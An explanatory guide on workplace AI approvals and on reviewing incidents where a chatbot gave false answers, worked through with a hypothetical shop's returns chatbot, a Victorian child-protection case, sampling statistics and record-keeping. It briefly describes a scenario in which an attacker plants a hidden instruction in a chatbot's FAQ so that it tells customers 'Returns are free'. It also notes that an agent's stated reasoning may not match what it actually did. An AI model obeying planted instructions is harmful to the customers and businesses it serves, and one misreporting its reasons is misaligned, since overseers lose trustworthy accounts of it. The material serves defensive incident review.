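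But most questions don't lead to a decision that is hard to reverse. If HR checks only the quarter of answers that come before someone gives notice or changes a plan, the checks take 10 hours and the shop still saves about 57 hours. So the objection is strong against checking every output, but fairly weak when checks are limited to particular decisions. It is strongest where almost every output leads to a serious decision and a check takes as long as the work itself, and in those cases an assistant may not be worth having.

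Another worry is that strict rules lead people to use AI in secret, where nobody can supervise it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found cases of this. Three participants used AI on their personal laptops rather than on company devices. One who sometimes supervised colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to their use. For some of these workers, the tools were more than a convenience. One explained that without them, reading a chat message during a meeting meant pressing a series of buttons while everyone waited.

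A few interviews can't show how often bans have this effect, and people have other reasons for secrecy. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study that *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Some of them may have worried that admitting it would make them look replaceable.

Still, the objection is a good reason not to ban AI outright or require approval for every small task. The shop could let staff use approved tools freely for work that is easy to redo, such as a first draft of a poster, and require written approval only for uses that affect someone's job, pay, health or money. Staff have less reason to hide their AI use when the permitted way of using it is quick, and a disabled employee should not have to choose between breaking a rule and falling behind.

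### When the approved use is the mistake

An approval can itself be wrong. New York City meant its chatbot to tell business owners the rules. An owner who asked it about tips would have been using it as the city intended, and would have received advice that was illegal to follow. An audit that looked only for unapproved use would have missed this problem.

An approval can even make this kind of harm more likely. Employees may reasonably assume that someone has tested the benefits assistant on the questions they are allowed to ask, so they have less reason to doubt its answers. If the head of HR approved it without testing it on part-time contracts, hundreds of people may rely on testing that never happened. Those employees followed the rules, so the fault lies with the decision to approve the assistant.

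Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The shop could adopt a similar rule for systems that are not high-risk by naming someone who can withdraw an approval the same day. It should also record what the signatory tested and what they left out, so that anyone reviewing the approval after something has gone wrong can see the reasons for it.

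## How to review an incident of this kind

When an organisation learns that its chatbot has been giving false answers, it has to stop them and then find the people who acted on them. Published incident response guides help much more with stopping the answers than with finding those people.

### What the guides cover

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has no chapter on false output that occurs without an attack, but its general advice to work out an incident's "blast radius" is useful here. The blast radius includes the number of customers or important business decisions that erroneous output influenced, and any other systems that use the output. The guide does not explain how to find those customers or decisions.

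The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project hosted by the standards organisation OASIS, leaves a similar gap in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework lists "Unexpected/Harmful Outputs" as a type of incident, but all six of its sample playbooks deal with attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data. Its questions for investigators cover bypassed safeguards, altered prompts, harmful content, leaked information and other tampering, but not whether anybody acted on the content.

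Some guides say that false output belongs in a response plan. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an older article from an association of privacy professionals, advises companies to plan for inaccurate outputs as well as attacks. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation by a manager at Google, classes hallucinations as AI incidents, separate from cybersecurity incidents. This distinction helps a company decide who should respond, but it doesn't cover how to respond.

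Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* is more practical. It divides the work into three stages:

- In the first hour, responders block the inputs known to cause harm, turn on filters or restrict access.
- Over the first 24 hours, they look for related outputs and widen those measures to cover them.
- Over the following days or weeks, they fix the cause.

Responders should be able to take at least one of the first-hour measures within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause.

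The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is more about preparation. It rates AI systems on observability, which is how well operators can see what a system did and why, and controllability, which is how precisely they can stop the faulty part without shutting down the rest. In one of its invented scenarios, a company's AI gives a business partner wrong instructions because some of its training data was mislabeled. The developer of the base model says the model is fine, the firm that adapted it lacks the training logs, and nobody finds the cause. In the improved version, software traces the bad data and restores the model before any person gets involved.

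Microsoft's stages are more useful to a company during an incident, while the Japanese framework is more useful beforehand, since nobody can add missing logs afterwards. Both concentrate on repairing the system. Even the improved version of the Japanese scenario doesn't mention withdrawing instructions that had already gone out.

Two other documents help with particular steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that investigators need. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a report form with separate fields for a system's intended use and its actual use.

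### A review of 796 child protection cases

*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, is one of the few detailed public accounts of a review. A worker in the state's families department had used ChatGPT to draft a report that would help a court decide whether a young child needed protection. The report credited the parents with providing "age-appropriate toys", although one of the toys was evidence of the risk to the child. The worker's manager had reviewed and approved the report.

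About a week after the department submitted the report, one of its lawyers noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, replaced it and told the people affected. Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found 100 with signs that somebody might have used ChatGPT. None of these seemed to have a risk assessment as badly distorted as the one in the original report.

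The reviewers often couldn't tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice, which was also a problem in the unit, and they sometimes disagreed. But the department was sensibly looking for any closed case that needed further action, because a child at risk needs help whether a person or a chatbot wrote the bad assessment.

### Ten steps

The table lists the steps of a full review and the source of each. Steps marked "Inferred" follow from the kind of harm involved and have no direct support in a published guide.

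| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Stop further harm | Published: Microsoft, CoSAI, IAPP |
| Keep the prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and version numbers | Published: CoSAI, Ezell and colleagues |
| Check for compromise | Published: OWASP, CoSAI |
| Repeat the question many times | Partly published: Microsoft recommends repeated tests after a fix. Using them to study the original error is inferred |
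| Find similar outputs | Partly published: Microsoft recommends looking for related outputs. The sampling method is ordinary statistics |
| Trace who received and copied the output | Partly published: OWASP includes other systems that use the output. Tracing people is inferred |
| List the decisions affected | Partly published: OWASP says to count them but not how |
| Remake those decisions without the output | Inferred, with the Victorian review as a precedent |
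| Tell and compensate the people harmed | Telling them is published: CoSAI. Compensation is inferred |
| Compare actual use with approved use | Partly published: *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* has a field for each. Using the organisation's own approval is inferred |

The guides become less specific as the review moves from the system to the people who used it. The later steps are therefore less well tested, and organisations should expect to adapt them.

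Few false answers justify all ten steps, because a busy chatbot can give hundreds a day and most do little damage. Microsoft judges severity largely by who is affected and how, so a wrong answer about medicine matters more than one in a quiz. For a minor error, a company could correct the source, keep a copy of the records and check a sample of other answers.

### Stopping the harm and keeping the evidence

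Suppose the electronics shop's chatbot has been telling some customers that they can return opened laptops within 30 days, when the shop only accepts them in a sealed box. Microsoft advises stopping the harm before investigating it, while CoSAI advises copying the evidence before any containment. The shop can stop the harm and still preserve the evidence by first switching off the chatbot or sending refund questions to staff, which takes a minute and doesn't change the logs or documents. It should then copy the evidence before replacing the policy file or updating the model, because either would change it.

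*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on how to investigate AI systems, advises first collecting the evidence that will disappear soonest, even if longer-lasting evidence would prove more. For example, if a shop's chatbot supplier deletes conversations after 30 days, the shop should export them immediately, before interviewing its staff.

For each answer, CoSAI recommends recording the time, user, prompt, answer and model version, the documents the model retrieved, any tools it called, and an identifier that links related records. The shop needs the exact answer the customer saw, because the model may write something different next time. The shop should also keep the standing instructions and, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

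These records also help the shop check for an attack by comparing the model, the instructions and the documents with the versions it approved, and seeing who last edited each file. In another of the AI Safety Institute's invented scenarios, a call-centre chatbot starts telling everyone "Returns are free" because an attacker has hidden an instruction in its list of common questions. The developer and the firm that adapted the model both report that everything looks normal, and investigators find no trace of the instruction. With a record of which document the chatbot retrieved for each answer, they would have known where to start looking. Even with good records, a check that finds nothing doesn't fully rule out an attack.

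The shop should then ask the customer's question again many times, with the same model, instructions and documents. If the chatbot gives the false answer one time in ten, five tries will all give the right answer 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and an employee could easily conclude that the customer had misread the answer. The shop needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. It should repeat the test after the repair and include differently worded questions.

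### How many customers received the false answer

The chatbot has had 10,000 conversations about refunds since the shop last updated its policy file. Reading them all would take about 330 hours at two minutes each, so an employee reads a random sample of 200. The false policy appears in 18 of them, or 9%, which gives a best estimate of 900 affected conversations among the 10,000.

The true number could be quite different, because another 200 conversations would probably have given a different count. The simplest formula for a 95% range is

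0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200),

which gives 5% to 13%. A better method for small percentages, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate at which a result of 9% would not be surprising. It gives 5.8% to 13.8%, or roughly 580 to 1,380 conversations. Reading 800 conversations instead of 200 would make the range about half as wide.

The estimate works only if the shop draws the sample at random from all the conversations. If it sampled only conversations that led to a complaint, the rate would probably be much higher, and the shop could not apply it to the other customers. The employee also needs a clear rule for what counts as false, because an answer that gives the right period but leaves out the sealed box would mislead a customer just as badly.

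An estimate of 900 customers is enough to show that the problem is serious and to set aside money for it. But the shop has identified only the 18 customers in the sample, so it can't write to the rest.

### Finding them by name

To find the others, the shop can search all 10,000 conversations for words such as "opened", "unsealed" and "30 days". It could also have a language model flag any answer that seems to let a customer return an opened laptop. The search should be broad, because an employee can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but nobody will look again at a conversation it missed.

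The 18 known cases provide a quick test of the search, which needs more work if it misses any of them. But finding all 18 is only weak evidence that the search works, because whoever designed it had probably read them. Even if they hadn't, a search that misses 15% of the false answers would still find all 18 about one time in twenty.

Suppose the search flags 1,500 conversations. Staff read them in about 50 hours and find the false policy in 870. They then read a random sample of 300 from the 8,500 conversations the search did not flag and find no errors.

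Even though all 300 randomly chosen conversations were clean, as many as 85 of the 8,500 unflagged conversations could still contain the false policy. If 1% of them did, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The usual rule of thumb gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the sample size, and 3 ÷ 300 is 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would have to read about 3,000 conversations and find no errors.

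Reading that many would be excessive for a returns policy, but not for a chatbot that gives drug doses. The shop could instead put a notice on its website and tell the returns desk to expect a few more customers with the same story. It needs the notice anyway, because some of the people in the 870 conversations will have used the chatbot without logging in, so the shop has no address for them.

### From the answer to the decision

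The shop now knows who received the false answer. It still needs to trace the output consumption: who read the answer, where they copied it and what they decided because of it. The fields that CoSAI recommends don't track the answer beyond the user who asked the question, so the shop has to look for the rest elsewhere.

Sales records are the best source on how customers were affected. Suppose 310 customers bought a laptop after talking to the chatbot, and the returns desk later refused to take back 45 of the laptops because they had been opened. Those 45 customers very probably lost money. The other 265 may be happy with their laptops, or may have wanted to return them and given up when they saw the real policy. Customers who bought nothing are unlikely to have lost anything.

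Staff can spread an answer much further than customers can. Suppose a sales assistant asked the same chatbot about opened boxes and copied the answer onto the information sheet by the till, and colleagues who never used the chatbot then repeated it to customers for weeks. The shop can look for copies by searching its emails and shared documents for a distinctive phrase from the answer, such as "even if the box has been opened". This won't find paraphrases or anything said aloud, so somebody also has to ask staff whether they passed the answer on.

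The shop would do better to speak to the few employees who received the false answer than to send a general email. When the Victorian department wrote to nearly 900 employees who had visited the ChatGPT website, asking for examples of constructive and safe use, ten replied, according to OVIC. The shop's manager can show each employee the exact words of the false answer and ask whom they told. Employees are more likely to answer honestly if the manager makes clear that the purpose is to reach customers, not to punish anyone.

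### Whether the output changed the decision

A person who receives a false answer may still make the decision they would have made anyway. The guides offer little help in determining whether the answer changed the decision. Four kinds of evidence can help, as shown by the example of the manager who used an AI-generated meeting summary to argue for dismissing a salesperson. The summary wrongly reported that the salesperson had refused to work towards a new target.

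Timing can show that an AI output didn't influence a decision. If the manager sent the dismissal letter on Monday and the summary appeared on Tuesday, the summary didn't cause the dismissal. If the manager was only leaning towards dismissal before Tuesday, the summary may still have convinced them. The shop's owner, who approved the dismissal on Wednesday, may have had no view until the summary arrived. Reviewers therefore have to check the timing for each person involved in the decision.

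Copied wording is good evidence that someone read the output. The manager's written case repeats a sentence from the summary, so the manager plainly read that sentence. This doesn't prove that it influenced the manager, because people often add a convenient quotation to an argument they have already made. The absence of copied wording proves even less, since the owner could have relied on the sentence without repeating it.

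The reader's own account of why they acted is useful but needs checking. A manager who fears blame may say the AI's summary made no difference, and a customer who hopes for compensation may say the chatbot's answer was decisive. Even honest people may not know what persuaded them. It helps to ask an open question, such as "Why did you decide to dismiss this person?", before mentioning the summary.

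OVIC shows how to test a person's account against other evidence. The child protection worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information, and no log could confirm or disprove this. OVIC rejected the denial on the balance of probabilities. The suspect passages were full of names, colleagues had seen the worker enter clients' names, and someone who used ChatGPT to save time was unlikely to have removed every name from the text and put them all back afterwards.

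The last kind of evidence is the rest of the file. Someone who has not seen the summary can listen to the recording, look at the sales figures and any earlier warnings, and decide whether they justify dismissal. If they clearly do, the summary probably made little difference to the outcome, but if there is no good case for dismissal without the summary, it probably mattered a great deal.

OVIC concluded that the flawed court report had not changed any decision by the child protection service or the court, but did not explain how it had tested this. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, because the court had already removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders and the lawyer caught the errors within about a week.

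An organisation can much more easily tell whether a system's output changed a decision if people record a provisional decision before they see the output. Doctors answered first in the experiment with the dermatology system CORA, so the experiment could show exactly when they changed their minds. Recording a provisional decision takes more time, so it makes sense mainly for decisions that are serious and hard to reverse.

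Many cases will remain uncertain, and the response to them should depend on the consequences of being wrong. If a remedy is cheap, the shop can treat every uncertain case as affected. For instance, asking 45 customers to prove that they relied on the chatbot could easily hurt the shop more, in staff time and lost goodwill, than taking back a few laptops from people who would have bought them anyway.

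### Correcting the decisions as well as the model

Once the shop repairs its chatbot, the next customer gets the right answer, but the 45 customers still own laptops they can't return, the sheet by the till is still wrong, and the salesperson is still out of a job. A repair can also make things harder for the people already affected. A customer who goes back to the chatbot to prove what it said will now get the correct policy, and may seem to have misremembered or lied.

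The rest of the organisation may also seem to be working normally. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of public responses to AI incidents, uses an established theory of accidents to explain how a convincing error can survive review, get published and shape a decision even though every step works as it should. The sales assistant tried to inform colleagues and the returns desk applied the official policy, but continuing to do those jobs well will not identify the affected customers.

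The shop therefore has to reopen the decisions themselves. Someone who had no part in the dismissal should decide it again, using a file without the summary. The manager's written case may still repeat the summary, so the new decision should start from the recording, the sales figures and other original records. If the salesperson should not have lost the job, the shop may have to offer it back or pay compensation.

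If a new reviewer reaches a different decision, that doesn't prove the AI output caused the original one, because two careful people can disagree about the same case. An organisation with many decisions to review can measure how often this happens by including some that were made without the output. If the new reviewers would change 10% of those and 10% of the decisions made with it, the output probably made little difference overall. The organisation should still correct any decision that is plainly wrong.

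For the laptops, the simplest remedy is to honour the chatbot's answer. If each of the 45 customers would otherwise lose about €200, this costs the shop around €9,000. The shop should also write to the other 265 laptop buyers, quote the false sentence, give the correct policy and offer them a few weeks to return the machine. Some customers benefited from the error, because an assistant who believed the sheet took back their opened laptops. They did nothing wrong, so it would be unfair to ask them for the money back.

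Telling people that an incident affected them can cause distress. In Victoria, the child's parents and carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to the company behind ChatGPT. It is still better to tell people, but with care. A letter that covers what happened, what it means for the reader and whom to call will probably upset people less than a vague notice about "an issue with our AI system".

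The shop should also check that customers receive the remedy. Popchanovska and colleagues, who collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, caution that a report of compensation does not establish that anyone paid it or that it worked. Counting the letters sent does not show that customers received the remedy either. If only 12 of the 45 customers have returned their laptops after a month, someone should phone the other 33.

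Finally, the shop should compare what people did with what it had approved. The form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* has boxes for intended use, such as "Conversational AI" and "Hiring/recruitment", and a blank space for actual use. "Conversational AI" covers almost anything people do with a chatbot, so the shop's own written approval is a better basis for comparison. The manager used the meeting summary for something the shop had never considered, so the shop needs to set a clearer limit. The customers used the returns chatbot as the shop intended, so the mistake was in the approval or in the testing behind it.

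### Missing records and private ones

This kind of review depends on records that may not exist. The Victorian department's logs showed who had visited the ChatGPT website but not their prompts or the responses, so its reviewers had to look for clues such as American spelling and unusually sophisticated language. These clues are weak because some people write that way and an employee can easily edit them out.

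Suppliers may also delete records before anyone knows there is a problem. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a customer tries to return a laptop on the thirtieth day and complains a day later, the supplier may have just deleted the conversation. The shop should keep its own copy for at least as long as customers are likely to report a problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when a system helps people make financial decisions.

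Storing conversations for a long time conflicts with privacy. They can reveal an illness, a debt or a complaint about a manager, and OWASP warns that keeping people's prompts for analysis may raise privacy concerns. Microsoft notes that minimal logging and anonymous inputs make it harder to establish what a user saw, and recommends resolving this conflict before an incident. If the logs were fully anonymous, the shop also couldn't refund anyone, because it would know that 870 conversations contained the false answer but not who the customers were.

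As a compromise, the shop could replace customers' names with codes and store the list linking the two separately, where only a few people can open it, and only after a confirmed incident. Employees who read the sample don't need to know who the customers are. The shop could also keep the chatbot's answers and the versions of its documents for a year but delete customers' messages sooner. It would lose some context but could still find most of the false policies. Employees' questions deserve similar protection, as in the benefits assistant's restricted log.

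The supplier may hold records that the shop has never had. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* explains that investigators with different levels of access will collect different evidence about the same incident, and that an outsider without the supplier's help sees only inputs, outputs, timing and other visible behaviour. The shop can show that the chatbot's answers changed on 3 May but may need the supplier to confirm that it updated the model that day. A supplier that fears a claim has little reason to volunteer this information, so the shop should ask for access before signing the contract. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of model changes, export logs within a few days and stop deleting records when the shop reports an incident.

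### When agents pass the output on

Tracing is hardest when no person read the false output, because reviewers have nobody to interview about why it was relied on. Suppose the shop replaces its returns desk with AI agents. One reads the policy and writes a summary, another uses the summary to decide on each return, and a third emails the customer. If the summary is wrong, the shop may refuse hundreds of valid returns before an employee sees any of them.

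Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include unclear tasks, faulty tools and bad information. Cognitive errors are observable failures in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. They use this last term for analysis and don't assume that agents think as people do.

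A log of the final answer is often not enough to tell these causes apart. In one example, a customer-support agent normally looks up a person's order history before giving advice. The service that supplies the history limits requests, so the agent sometimes can't reach it and gives generic advice instead. The advice would look like an ordinary model error. Only the record of the failed request would show what had happened, and retraining the model would not prevent it from happening again.

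Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including the software that connects the model to its tools. They also recommend recording what each tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after the agent used it. The agent's written reasoning can help too, but they caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. An agent might write that it refused a customer's return because the box was open when it had followed a faulty summary.

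The shop's most useful precaution is a shared identifier that stays with each piece of output. If the wrong summary is number 4127 and every later decision records the summaries it used, one search will list every customer whose return depended on that summary. Without that link, the shop would have to reopen every return the agents refused. CoSAI's list already includes an identifier that connects activity across systems, though mainly to help investigators reconstruct security incidents.

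Even a complete trail covers only the shop's own systems. If a customer's personal agent reads the refusal, cancels the return and orders a replacement battery from another shop, the first shop's records will end with the email it sent. The shop can send a correction to the same address, but the agent may already have acted and may not connect the correction with the battery it ordered. The correction should therefore state which message was wrong and what the recipient may want to undo, in words the customer can understand without the agent's help.
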